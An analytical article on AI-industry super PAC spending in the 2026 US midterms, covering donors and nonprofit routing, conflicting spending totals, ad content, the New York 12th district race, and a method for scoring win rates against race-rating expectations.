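The industry's money starts with a few named people. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $12.5 million to the network's lead committee on 11 February 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker by the writer Molly White. On 24 February the lead committee, which doesn't buy ads about candidates, sent $5 million each to Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). In June, Think Big paid the firm Lantern Production Consultants about $254,000 for digital ads and text messages supporting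 Representative Yvette Clarke of New York, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an online log of filings. A third affiliate, Building the Future, began running ads in mid-October for candidates who favour data centers.

Most of Public First's money comes from a nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that by late October the nonprofit had funded three super PACs: $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which backs Democrats; $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans; and $1 million to Public First PAC. Public First PAC also takes money from named donors, including $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and passes nearly all of it to the other two.

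Giving through a nonprofit can keep a donor's name out of FEC reports. An FEC report from Jobs and Democracy lists Public First Action as the donor but doesn't show who funded Public First Action. The public knows that Anthropic gave the nonprofit $40 million because Anthropic announced it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic also barred the use of its money on elections. But a gift for public education lets a nonprofit spend more of its other money on elections, so the restriction doesn't show how much election spending Anthropic made possible.

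Leading the Future has its own nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't name its donors either. WIRED (2026) reported that the nonprofit paid social media influencers, who don't always disclose who is funding a post. In May the network endorsed 16 Republican state legislators and promoted them through the nonprofit's "awareness campaigns", so there is no public record of the cost.

Money can also be hard to trace after it leaves a super PAC. The Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter election-money rules, complained to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission had routed over 90% of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence (Birnbaum, 2026). If so, their spending reports show which candidate the money was for but not who ultimately received it. Groups can pay for a campaign through someone else's committee, too. Public First Action gave $500,000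 to Abundant Future, a super PAC that spent $621,000 against a California congressional candidate, Saikat Chakrabarti. A search of Public First's own committees would miss that spending.

### What the public learns in days and what takes weeks

A group must report independent expenditures within 48 hours once it has spent $10,000 on a race. In the last 20 days before an election, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. Donations and transfers between committees appear only in periodic reports. The last report before the midterms ran to 14 October, and the next, covering 15 October to 23 November, was due on 3 December. Voters therefore could not look up donations made after 14 October until the election was over.

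A committee's spending can become public before its donors do. By 1 December, Transformer listed $2.51 million in spending by Building the Future, all of it for Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Transformer listed no donations to the committee because its fundraising figures stopped at 30 September. The post-election report should name the donors, though it may name only Leading the Future.

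Other December filings show that the network's main donors also gave elsewhere. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave $2.5 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026). MAGA Inc.'s *FEC Form 3X* (2026) shows receipts of $9.9 million for the whole period, so the pair probably supplied about half. Miller and colleagues put the two men's political giving for the cycle at $116 million, mainly to Republicans, of which $50 million went to Leading the Future. The other $66 million should not be counted as AI money, since both men have many other interests in Washington. But a Republican candidate who benefited from it might hesitate to annoy them over AI.

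The fast reports can also be wrong. In March, Jobs and Democracy reported $1 million of spending against Jesse Jackson Jr., a Democrat in Illinois, then amended every line to zero. A tally based on the first version would overstate spending on the safety side by $1 million.

### Why one campaign has several totals

A network's money can be pledged, raised, transferred or spent, and news reports often use whichever figure is available. The figures for Leading the Future range from $28 million to $140 million.

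| What the figure counts | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Money the network said it and its affiliates had raised, April | $140 million | Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) |
| Money the lead committee reported raising, to 14 October | $76.0 million | Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028* (2026) |
| Transfers from the lead committee to other committees, to 14 October | $47 million | Libnanews |
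| Midterm spending, after the election | At least $54 million | NDTV Profit |
| Independent expenditures by the network's affiliates, November | $37.3 million | Citation Needed |
| Independent expenditures on the industry side, 6 November | $27.9 million | Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, using Transformer's tracker |

From the start, announced sums were much larger than those reported to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The network said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), but Leading the Future's *FEC Form 3X* (2026) shows $50.3 million for that year. The difference may have been pledges or gifts to the nonprofit.

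Koltai also gives $125 million, but cites FEC filings and says the money came from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. That is about $50 million more than the lead committee has reported raising in total. The most likely explanation is that the filings list the firm's $50 million twice, once under the firm's name and once under its two founders' names. Adding both entries to the Brockmans' $25 million gives exactly $125 million.

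Transfers cause the same problem. The lead committee transferred $47 million, and the affiliates spent $37.3 million. Adding the two gives $84.3 million, more than the $80.8 million that Citation Needed found the whole network had raised.

The $54 million is harder to explain. The lead committee had paid out $52.2 million by 14 October, mostly in transfers, so the figure may come from that total. It could also include spending that federal independent expenditures leave out, such as salaries, the nonprofit's ads and the $2 million for Byron Donalds, who was running for a state office.

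Two trackers put the network's total spending at $37.3 million and $27.9 million, although both draw on the same FEC reports, and the lower figure looks wrong. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that the network spent $27.38 million on primaries. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's analysis, reports another $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October. The sum is $34.8 million with a week of campaigning left, which is much closer to the higher total.

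Public First says it spent more than $63 million. The tracker lists $44.4 million for all groups on the safety side, including some unrelated to Public First, such as Guardrails Alliance. So at least $18.6 million of Public First's total isn't in the tracker. Some of it went to other committees, including $3 million to one supporting Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53. Some paid for issue ads, which the nonprofit doesn't have to itemise, and outsiders can't check the rest.

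Which side was ahead therefore depends on whether one counts money raised or money spent on candidates. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reported that safety groups were far behind in fundraising. By November they were ahead in reported spending on candidates, even using the higher figure for the industry, because Leading the Future had left so much of its money unspent.

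### What the advertisements were about

Koltai examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns by the two networks. Leading the Future funded an ad in Utah saying that voters could trust the Democrat Ben McAdams because he had "fought back against MAGA", and another in Texas calling the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Public First's affiliates ran two ads in Texas with opposite messages about Trump, one supporting a Republican and the other a Democrat. None of these four ads mentioned AI.

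Most of the television ads were like this too. The Los Angeles Times (2026) quotes one from Leading the Future's side that praised Representative Val Hoyle of Oregon for standing up to "big pharma", and one from Public First's side that quoted Trump's praise of Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah. Someone who voted for Hoyle after seeing that ad may have been voting against drug companies, but they weren't voting for a federal law that overrides state AI rules, because the ad didn't mention one.

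Both networks could afford to test messages, so their usual choice to leave AI out of their ads is some evidence of what they believed. Leading the Future had a fairly obvious reason to avoid the subject, since most voters want more regulation. Public First had the popular side of the argument and still mostly left it out, which suggests that its strategists didn't think AI would decide many votes. Polls on issue priority also suggest that it wouldn't. It's also possible that the sponsors simply wanted their candidates to win and be grateful, and that generic ads were the cheapest way to do it.

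### The retreat from the general election

In an analysis for The Intercept, Sledge compared FEC records with independent race ratings and found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The two super PAC networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries.

Leading the Future's explanation is that money does more in a primary, where candidates are less well known and still forming their views on AI. That is reasonable for safe seats, which the primary effectively decides. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen thinks instead that the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout" and pulled back. The network still reported $34 million in cash in the last weeks of the campaign, a lot to leave unspent when control of Congress is at stake. But it has also said it will spend in 2028, so it may have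 been saving for that.

It spent heavily in only one general election race, backing Graham. Totals for that race range from "over $2 million", which counts only American Mission, to Citation Needed's $5.2 million, which adds Building the Future and late filings. Graham lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most AI and crypto money in competitive races went to losing candidates.

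### New York's 12th district

The two networks opposed each other directly in one major race, the June 2026 Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI. Think Big spent about $8 million against him. Citation Needed's breakdown by candidate shows that this was all of the network's negative spending in the cycle.

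Counts of the money spent for Bores differ much more:

- The filing log has $10.8 million by the day before the primary, from Jobs and Democracy alone.
- Sledge's total for both networks, for and against, is $21.3 million, which leaves about $13 million for Bores.
- NDTV Profit gives $15 million from Public First.
- Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, gives $19 million from all pro-safety super PACs.

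The last figure probably includes Dream NYC, a separate super PAC whose main donors were two people who work on AI safety, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. The group had spent more than $1.7 million when the Los Angeles Times wrote about the race in June.

Much of the spending was a response to the other side's spending. In early June, Think Big reported spending another $2.13 million against Bores in a single filing. Jobs and Democracy had spent less than $4 million on the race by 10 June, then spent nearly $7 million more by 22 June. Both networks had a reason to avoid being seen to lose, so they could spend this much without believing that one vote out of 435 in the House was worth it.

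In this race, some of the ads did discuss AI. An early one against Bores said laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Later ads attacked his character instead. One brought up past support from Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted crypto executive, and asked whether Bores should be "shaping AI safety for our kids". By then, a network that wants light rules was using concern about AI safety to try to defeat the author of a safety law. The ads for Bores praised the RAISE Act.

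Micah Lasher, another state legislator, won with 39% of the vote. He promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores and told both companies not to expect any influence.

Leading the Future opposed Bores, who lost, but it can't show that its $8 million was the reason. Lasher was already the favourite, had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, and won even though Bores's AI backers outspent Think Big by about two to one. Public First stood by a legislator who had taken a risk, and the fight may have drawn attention to AI, as Bores argues. Lasher's views are similar to Bores's, so Leading the Future didn't get a friendlier member of Congress, but that doesn't make the result a victory for Public First. The result also doesn't show that voters rejected AI regulation, because they weren't offered a choice on it.

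### Candidates and donors who went their own way

Donalds took Leading the Future's help and then supported state AI rules. McAdams is a less clear case. The network spent $1.1 million on McAdams, who after winning called for "federal guardrails" to ensure that AI development "happens carefully and transparently". The network also says it wants federal rules, so any disagreement may emerge only when the details are set. Representative Jimmy Panetta of California, another beneficiary, sounded closer to the network's position and stressed innovation and competitiveness.

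Both sides supported Kevin Hern, an Oklahoma Republican running for the Senate. Defending Our Values spent $808,000 on him and American Mission spent $221,000. The two networks disagree about whether states should keep their AI laws, so they can't both have been trying to secure the same vote. Hern was the strong favourite, and both probably wanted a friendly hearing from a future senator.

Some candidates had no public position on AI to compare with the money they received. Transformer noted in March that two of Public First's Texas candidates, Alexandra Mealer and Colin Allred, had said little in public about AI. Public First said both had "strong views" in private. By contrast, Wiener and Manny Rutinel, whom Public First helped into the House, wrote state AI laws before they got any of its money.

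Some donors changed course as well. Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave Leading the Future $25 million in 2025. Brockman planned to give another $25 million but backed out in September 2026, after the Bores race had set off an outcry among OpenAI's employees. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the only Democratic donor the network had named, said in October that he would not donate again. He had given only $500,000, but the network lost its best evidence that it was bipartisan. But Andreessen and Horowitz had doubled their contribution in February, and Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action rose from $20 million to $40 million over the year.

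Campaign spending measures how strongly a few donors feel and what they expect to happen. Four people gave $75 million of the $76 million that Leading the Future's lead committee raised. If one couple backs out of giving another $25 million, the committee will have about a quarter less than it might have had, even though the views of 150 million voters haven't changed. Donors also tend to back candidates they think will win, and they will give more to shape a law they expect soon, just as companies will lobby harder.

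### Whether money can deter without changing a vote

The main objection to this reading is that the money was also meant to influence politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the spending was partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". A legislator who reads that a group spent $8 million against the sponsor of an AI bill may decide to work on something else. That would affect policy even if the ads changed no votes in Manhattan.

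On this view, spending on likely winners also makes sense. Transformer argued in March that Leading the Future's easy wins served as a warning to candidates who hadn't yet taken a position on AI. Paul Jorgensen, a campaign finance scholar, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the money "will certainly have an effect on how members of Congress vote". The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) makes a similar case, drawing on the history of political spending by the oil, drug and crypto industries.

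Crypto is the closest precedent. The industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $200 million around the 2024 elections, and Congress then passed a law on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. Leading the Future copied Fairshake's structure and shares a strategist with it. But the crypto law also had the president's support, and few voters probably had an opinion on stablecoins, whereas AI companies have to work against a public that is already aware of them. The stablecoin law is some evidence that money can help pass a bill an industry wants, but it doesn't show that fear of Fairshake kept anyone from opposing it.

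There is little direct evidence on whether campaign money deters legislators from regulating AI, and it points both ways. Lasher watched the whole campaign against Bores up close and still promised the same agenda. Brad Carson of Public First told CNBC in July that more AI bills were appearing in Congress, though Carson has an interest in saying so. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser now at a progressive advocacy group, expects members to be "much more frightened" of voters than of AI money. But a count of bills can't rule out deterrence, because the bills that nervous legislators never write leave no record.

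A better test would compare legislators who face a serious primary challenge with those who don't. If the Bores campaign frightened legislators, the first group should have sponsored fewer AI safety bills after June 2026 than before, relative to the second. The new Congress will provide enough bills for this test, but the results will be hard to interpret. The November results gave members a reason to sponsor such bills, which could hide the effect of any fear of the networks' money.

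## Correcting win rates for incumbents, safe seats and uncontested races

A group's win rate depends as much on which races it enters as on what it does in them. In 2026, Leading the Future, the network that wants light AI rules, won with 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress (85%), and Public First won with 10 of its 17 (59%). These rates are hard to compare because the two networks entered very different races. If Public First had also endorsed 31 candidates who had no opponent, its record would have been 41 of 48 too, even though those endorsements would not have gained anyone a vote.

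### What the records count

Two races were still uncalled when NDTV Profit counted Leading the Future's wins. One was the Senate race in Mississippi, where the network backed the Republican incumbent, Cindy Hyde-Smith. The network's final record is therefore between 41 and 43 wins out of 48, or 85% to 90%.

CNBC reported that by early July, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries. Two of the other three hadn't faced voters yet, so the network had won 25 of 26, losing only with Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois. Public First had won 10 of 11, losing only with Alex Bores. The two win rates were close at that point, but Public First fell behind in November, when several of its nominees were running for seats that either party could win.

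News reports described these results very differently. In late June, Fortune (2026) concluded that AI companies were getting "very little in return" across 35 elections. Two weeks later, CNBC reported that nearly all the networks' candidates had won. After the general election, Chow (2026) wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that pro-AI super PACs had struggled to turn spending into victories. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans funded by either network had lost. That claim is based on a tally of only the closest races, so it doesn't conflict with 41 wins out of 48.

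Win rates also count every candidate equally, however much a group spent on them. According to Citation Needed's figures, Leading the Future's network spent $29.1 million supporting candidates. About $7.2 million of that, or a quarter, went to three candidates who lost, only 6% of the 48 it supported: Jackson, the South Carolina senator Darline Graham, and Aaron Flint, a House candidate in Montana. The record of 41 wins out of 48 also leaves out the network's most expensive campaign, against Bores, because it covers only candidates the network supported.

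### How a pro-Israel lobby reached 95%

The American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobby, cites a 95% win rate for the candidates it endorses. The Forward's *Is AIPAC a ‘monster’ that decides Congressional races?* tests whether that figure is evidence of power, using the primary and general election results of all 788 candidates that AIPAC's traditional political action committee backed in 2022 and 2024, and the same data for 17 other single-issue groups. About 86% of AIPAC's endorsements were of incumbents, who keep their seats in roughly 95% of general elections whoever pays for their campaigns.

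The calculation also depends on how often the 14% of AIPAC's candidates who weren't incumbents won. If AIPAC's incumbents won 95% of the time, the other candidates must have won 95% of the time too for the overall rate to be 95%. That is unlikely, since the others won about 91% of their primaries and then had to win a general election. If they won 80% of the time overall, AIPAC's incumbents must have won about 97% of the time, which is quite possible because a lobby can choose incumbents who are safer than average. So most of the 95% probably comes from backing incumbents, and some from backing the safest ones.

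In the same analysis, peer groups such as the National Rifle Association (NRA), the Sierra Club and Planned Parenthood had success rates above 95%, against AIPAC's 91%. But AIPAC backed only about 110 non-incumbents, so the gap amounts to four or five candidates. In primaries that finished within 10 percentage points, AIPAC's candidates won 79% of the time, compared with 84% for the NRA, 83% for Planned Parenthood and 88% for the Sierra Club.

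Those last figures have a flaw that would matter for AI money too. They cover only races with a close final margin, which the lobbies' help may have changed. If a group turned a two-point race into a 15-point win, the race would drop out of the sample. All four groups also won far more than half of their close primaries. They may have picked the stronger candidates, or their help may have made the difference, and comparing one lobby with another can't show which.

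The Forward published this as an opinion article defending AIPAC. Its author argues that the idea that the lobby secretly controls elections echoes an antisemitic trope, and so had a reason to look for evidence that AIPAC is ordinary. The correction for incumbency is still sound, but the study covers only AIPAC's traditional committee, which can give money directly to candidates. AIPAC's super PAC, which buys advertising, is more comparable to Leading the Future.

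### The races that Leading the Future chose

Most seats in the House of Representatives are not competitive. In 2024, the winner led by at least 10 points in more than four in five races, and in a typical recent election a few dozen of the 435 races had no candidate from one of the two main parties. A group that picked the larger party's candidate in each district could expect nearly all its picks to win, even if it spent nothing.

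Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, according to a WIRED report that Stan cites. About half of the money went to Graham in South Carolina, so either the report counts that seat as safe or "mostly" refers to the number of races.

Many primaries were also safe for candidates Trump endorsed. Tiber Creek Group's *Halfway Through the Primaries* reports that all 170 congressional candidates Trump had endorsed had won their primaries by the middle of the year. Even allowing for luck, that record implies that an endorsed candidate's chance of losing was below about 2%. Trump prefers to endorse likely winners, so his endorsement may have helped them less than the record suggests, but a forecaster can predict that these candidates will win without knowing why.

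In May, Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* listed the network's next investments. Three were in Republican Senate primaries, and Trump had endorsed all three candidates:

- Julia Letlow in Louisiana was already the favourite in a runoff, after the incumbent had come third and dropped out of the race.
- Kurt Alme in Montana had the support of the retiring senator, who withdrew minutes before the filing deadline.
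- Kevin Hern in Oklahoma was the front-runner.

The network announced its support for Alme and Hern within weeks of their primaries, when the outcome was fairly clear. The same list included Jay Obernolte, an incumbent representative from California. Leading the Future described that choice as "standing behind proven legislative champions". That is a reason to reward him, but it doesn't indicate that he was in danger of losing.

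The network's record was weaker in open seats without an obvious favourite. Fortune (2026) reported that Illinois had an unusual number of open seats in its March primaries. Leading the Future spent the most there supporting Jackson, who lost, and Melissa Bean, who won. The crypto industry's Fairshake spent over $10 million against Juliana Stratton, who still won the Democratic nomination for the Senate.

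A group that backs candidates in hard races will have a lower win rate, whatever its influence. FiftyPlusOne, an elections website, found that candidates with progressive endorsements had a 55% success rate in 2026, and that the rate has been roughly the same since at least 2018. Many of these candidates were challenging long-serving Democrats. Public First had a similar win rate, 59%, and its candidates included challengers trying to take seats from the other party. So its lower rate doesn't show that voters liked stricter AI rules less.

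### Counting expected wins

A fairer measure compares a group's wins with the number it should have expected. Each candidate the group backs has a probability of winning, *p*, based on a race rating published before the group spent money on the race. The sum of these probabilities is the group's expected wins, *E*. Subtracting *E* from the group's actual wins, *W*, gives the wins that the ratings don't explain. An unopposed candidate has a *p* of 1 and adds one to both totals, so the 31 extra endorsements in the example above would leave Public First's *W* − *E* unchanged.

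Suppose a group backs 50 candidates:

- 40 are near-certain winners with a *p* of 0.98, which gives 39.2 expected wins
- 6 are favourites with a *p* of 0.85, which gives 5.1
- 4 are in toss-up races with a *p* of 0.50, which gives 2.0.

The expected number of wins is 46.3. If the races are independent, the standard deviation (the typical gap between actual and expected wins) is the square root of the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all 50 races, which is about √2.55, or 1.6. A group that won 46 races could advertise a 92% win rate, but it would be 0.3 wins below expectation, which is no evidence that it changed anything. Even a perfect record would be only 3.7 wins above expectation, and would happen by luck about 1% of the time.

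Races aren't independent, though, because a national swing moves many of them in the same direction. Suppose all 50 candidates belong to one party. In a good year for that party, their chances are 0.995, 0.95 and 0.75, and in a bad year 0.965, 0.75 and 0.25. If the two kinds of year are equally likely, the average chances and the expected total are the same as before. But the group can expect 48.5 wins in a good year and 44.1 in a bad one, and the standard deviation rises from 1.6 to about 2.7. A group with 43 wins would look unlucky if we treated the races as independent, but fairly normal once we account for the swing.

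Backing both parties reduces this problem, since a swing that hurts one party's candidates helps the other's. Leading the Future spent $18.8 million backing Republicans and $10.3 million backing Democrats. However, it backed the Republican in nearly all of its competitive general election races, so a swing against Republicans could still lower its win rate a lot.

### Scoring a real list

Citation Needed's *Elections* has most of the data needed for this calculation. It pairs races with ratings from the Cook Political Report, a nonpartisan forecaster, and has a "Goal achieved?" column for the AI super PACs' races. The answer is yes if the industry got the outcome it wanted, usually because a candidate it supported won or one it opposed lost. A yes doesn't show that the industry caused the outcome. Bores's defeat counts as a goal achieved, even though the winner had promised the same AI agenda.

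The same page also gives ratings for 20 of the candidates who received direct contributions from AI companies' executives and other industry donors but had no super PAC spending in their races. The contributions ranged from $36,500 to $231,300, which is very little for a Senate race and not much for a contested House race. They are unlikely to have changed who won, so *W* − *E* should be close to zero if the method works.

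The corrected win rate excludes six of the 20, because Dan Sullivan's Senate race in Alaska had no result, Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming didn't run, and four others lost their primaries. The November results for the remaining 14 are below, with rough probabilities for each of Cook's categories.

| Cook's rating of the seat | Candidates | *p* for each | Expected wins | Actual wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
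| Solid for the candidate's party | 8 | 0.99 | 7.92 | 8 |
| Likely for the candidate's party | 3 | 0.95 | 2.85 | 3 |
| Toss-up | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Lean for the other party | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Likely for the other party | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | | 11.47 | 11 |

Industry donors' candidates won 79% of these general elections, compared with the 82% expected from the ratings alone. In North Carolina's Senate race, the donors gave to both candidates, so they were certain to have backed the winner.

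Cook's race ratings estimate which party will win a seat, so they don't measure a candidate's chance of winning the primary. Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, for example, lost the primary to other Republicans in a seat rated "Solid" Republican. Scoring money spent in a primary therefore requires multiplying the chance of winning the nomination by the chance of then winning the seat. A candidate with a 0.9 chance at each stage has a 0.81 chance overall. "Solid" also covers both unopposed candidates and those with weak opponents, so counting uncontested races requires checking the list of candidates in each one.

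The ratings on Citation Needed's page date from 20 October for the Senate and 23 October for the House, months after the networks had done most of their spending. If a super PAC's ads had turned an underdog into a favourite by then, the rating would already include that improvement, and comparing it with the result would miss the ads' effect. Ratings from just before each group's first payment would be better for scoring the 2026 super PACs.

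### Party mattered more than which network paid

In November's contested races, a candidate's party predicted the result much better than their AI money did. The table below uses Gage's list of how the networks' candidates fared, but leaves out Scott Wiener's San Francisco seat, which no Republican was likely to win.

| Network | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
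| Public First | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

All four Democrats won, and all eight Republicans except Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska lost. Public First won half of these contests and Leading the Future won a quarter. This reverses their order in the headline records, but 12 candidates are too few to rank the two groups.

Gage says Leading the Future lost every competitive general election race it entered, meaning the races of Graham, Flint and Laurie Buckhout, a House candidate in North Carolina. Its one winner in the table, Representative Jared Moskowitz of Florida, received its help in the primary. Miller and colleagues report that Leading the Future spent over $300,000 on Moskowitz, whose Republican opponent in November, Scott Singer, had Public First's support. So in a year of public anger at AI companies, the industry's candidate beat the safety network's candidate in a close race, most likely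 because Moskowitz was the Democrat.

The swing made earlier descriptions of some seats look wrong. Before the primaries, Fox News described Flint's district as reliably Republican. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported in March that the network had won all three of its primaries in "red seats", two in Texas and one in North Carolina, "all but guaranteeing" three new allies in Congress. The North Carolina winner was apparently Buckhout, who then lost the general election.

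Incumbents usually win about 95% of general elections, but Republican incumbents were less safe in 2026. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, or roughly 18% of the 220 that Republicans had won in 2024, though some of those seats were open. Of the 20 candidates on Citation Needed's list, 14 were incumbents whose races had a result. All seven Democrats won, but only three of the seven Republicans did, and two of the four Republican losses were in primaries.

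Public First's Republican arm spent $7.04 million supporting eight candidates, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). About 60% of it went to the four Gage lists as losing: Singer, Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques and Alexandra Mealer. Gage's summary that the network's Republicans "mostly lost" leaves out Hern, John Cowan and Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, who are also on Transformer's list. Depending on how those three did, between one and four of the eight candidates won.

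Counting November wins can also misrepresent the effect of primary spending, which made up most of both networks' totals. Money that helped a Republican win a nomination achieved its purpose even if the nominee lost months later because of a national swing. Public First may have had its best chance of helping a candidate in a race that looks easy. Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, an incumbent, only narrowly won her primary, in which Public First spent $1.6 million supporting her.

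A rough estimate suggests that Leading the Future won slightly fewer races than expected. If 42 of its 48 candidates had a 0.98 chance of winning when the network chose them, and the other six (Graham, Flint, Buckhout, Moskowitz, Jackson and Hyde-Smith) had a 0.6 chance, the expected total was 44.8 wins. The network won between 41 and 43. These probabilities are guesses, and the swing against Republicans could easily explain a shortfall of two to four wins. On these assumptions, 41 wins out of 48 is not a sign of unusual power.

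In South Carolina, the correction depends heavily on when the rating was made. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, will be the state's first Democratic senator in more than two decades. In the spring, a forecaster would probably have given Graham a chance of winning well above 0.9. The network made its largest payments in the last weeks, when the race was close enough for Graham to need them. The loss puts the network almost a full win below expectation if we use a spring rating, and perhaps half a win below if we use a late one. Super PACs that step in to help struggling candidates will often look as if their money did harm.

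Republican groups with no connection to AI did just as badly in the closest Senate races. The Senate Leadership Fund, the party's main super PAC for the Senate, spent more than $558 million, and its candidates lost all five races where it spent the most. Fairshake spent $64 million trying to stop Sherrod Brown in Ohio and failed. Leading the Future would therefore probably have lost competitive races even if no voter had objected to AI money.

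### Eleven for eleven

Two groups that attacked candidates, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, had the best record of 2026. Both wanted to make support from the AI industry a liability for politicians. All five of Guardrails Alliance's general election targets lost, as did all six of Tomorrow Together's. Both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the 11 defeats involved 10 people.

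Nine of the 10 were Republicans. Nine losses would be impressive if each of them had an even chance of winning and the races were independent, because all nine would then lose only once in 512 tries. But if the swing had already cut each one's chance to 15%, all nine would lose about 23% of the time, and more often if the swing was moving them together. Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, reported the start of that group's campaign on 7 October and said it was aimed at competitive districts. Four weeks before an election, a group can see which incumbents are in trouble and choose its targets accordingly. Gage also cautions that the effects of the money and the wave are hard to separate.

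The tenth target, Representative Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat from Los Angeles, is the most informative because a swing towards the Democrats can't explain his loss. California sends the top two finishers in a primary to the general election whatever their party, so in such a Democratic district his opponent was probably another Democrat. The campaign over AI money may have helped that opponent, but Tiber Creek Group had also found that voters in safe Democratic seats were increasingly willing to choose younger and more progressive candidates. One race isn't enough to separate these two explanations.

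These groups can be scored fairly with the same method as Leading the Future, with *p* now the chance that the target would lose. If each of the 10 targets had a 0.85 chance of losing, the groups should have expected 8.5 defeats. They got 10, but luck alone would often produce a difference that large.

### Whether the money changed any votes

Beating expectations still wouldn't prove that a group's money caused the extra wins, since a group with good private polling could be better than the raters at spotting winners. Experiments on voters give more direct evidence. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments, including nine of their own, in which researchers or campaigns randomly chose which voters to contact. Their best estimate was that contact had, on average,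 no effect on whom people voted for in general elections. Campaigns could sometimes change minds months before an election, but the effect had usually faded by the time people voted.

Kalla and Broockman found more persuasion in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. This supports Leading the Future's argument that its money had more effect in primaries. It also suggests that the millions spent on Graham's behalf probably moved few votes. But most of the experiments tested mail, phone calls and home visits, and few tested television, where super PACs spend heavily. Other studies of television advertising have usually found small effects, though larger ones for less familiar offices than for the presidency. Ads that moved the vote by a few points could therefore have decided a close primary, but are unlikely to have decided a race in which the favourite led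 by 30 points.

If the ads change so few votes, donors need another reason to back people who are going to win anyway. In *The Financial Incumbency Advantage* (2014), the political scientists Alexander Fouirnaies and Andrew Hall compared places where a party had narrowly won a seat with places where it had narrowly lost. These places are otherwise similar, so a later difference in donations is probably due to holding the seat. Winning narrowly raised the party's share of donations at the next election by 20 to 25 percentage points, and most of the increase came from groups that wanted access to lawmakers. Donors were giving to people because they held office, which would produce high win rates even if the donations had no effect on elections.

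The direct donations on Citation Needed's list fit that pattern. Industry donors gave $108,887 to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, $104,300 to the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, and $96,000 to Jeffries's deputy, Katherine Clark. All three had "Solid" seats and needed no help to win. Fouirnaies and Hall studied donations to campaigns, not super PAC advertising, but a group that spends $500,000 on ads for a near-certain senator probably has similar aims.

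In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman also said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. After the Bores race, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quoted a critic who said the network had not celebrated the defeat and suspected it knew it wasn't responsible. The network may have had tactical reasons to stay quiet after a costly and unpopular fight, so its silence is weak evidence either way.

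There are too few close races for wins and losses to show whether a group's spending works. If its ads raised candidates' chances in toss-ups from 50% to 60%, which would be a very large effect, it would gain an average of 10 extra wins over 100 toss-ups, only twice the standard deviation of five. Leading the Future entered three or four competitive general elections. Vote margins are much more informative because they also show gains that don't change the winner, such as losing by one point instead of five. Researchers could compare each backed Republican's margin with Trump's 2024 margin in the same district, then do the same for Republicans in similar districts who had no AI money. Comparing the two groups would largely cancel out the national swing.

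That comparison would still be biased if the networks chose candidates who were about to rise or fall. Random assignment solves this problem. In early 2006, political scientists working with Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas randomly varied when and how heavily television ads ran in different parts of the state, and polled voters every day. The ads raised Perry's support noticeably, but most of the gain disappeared within about a week. A super PAC could run the same kind of experiment in a primary and use the election result as the final measure.

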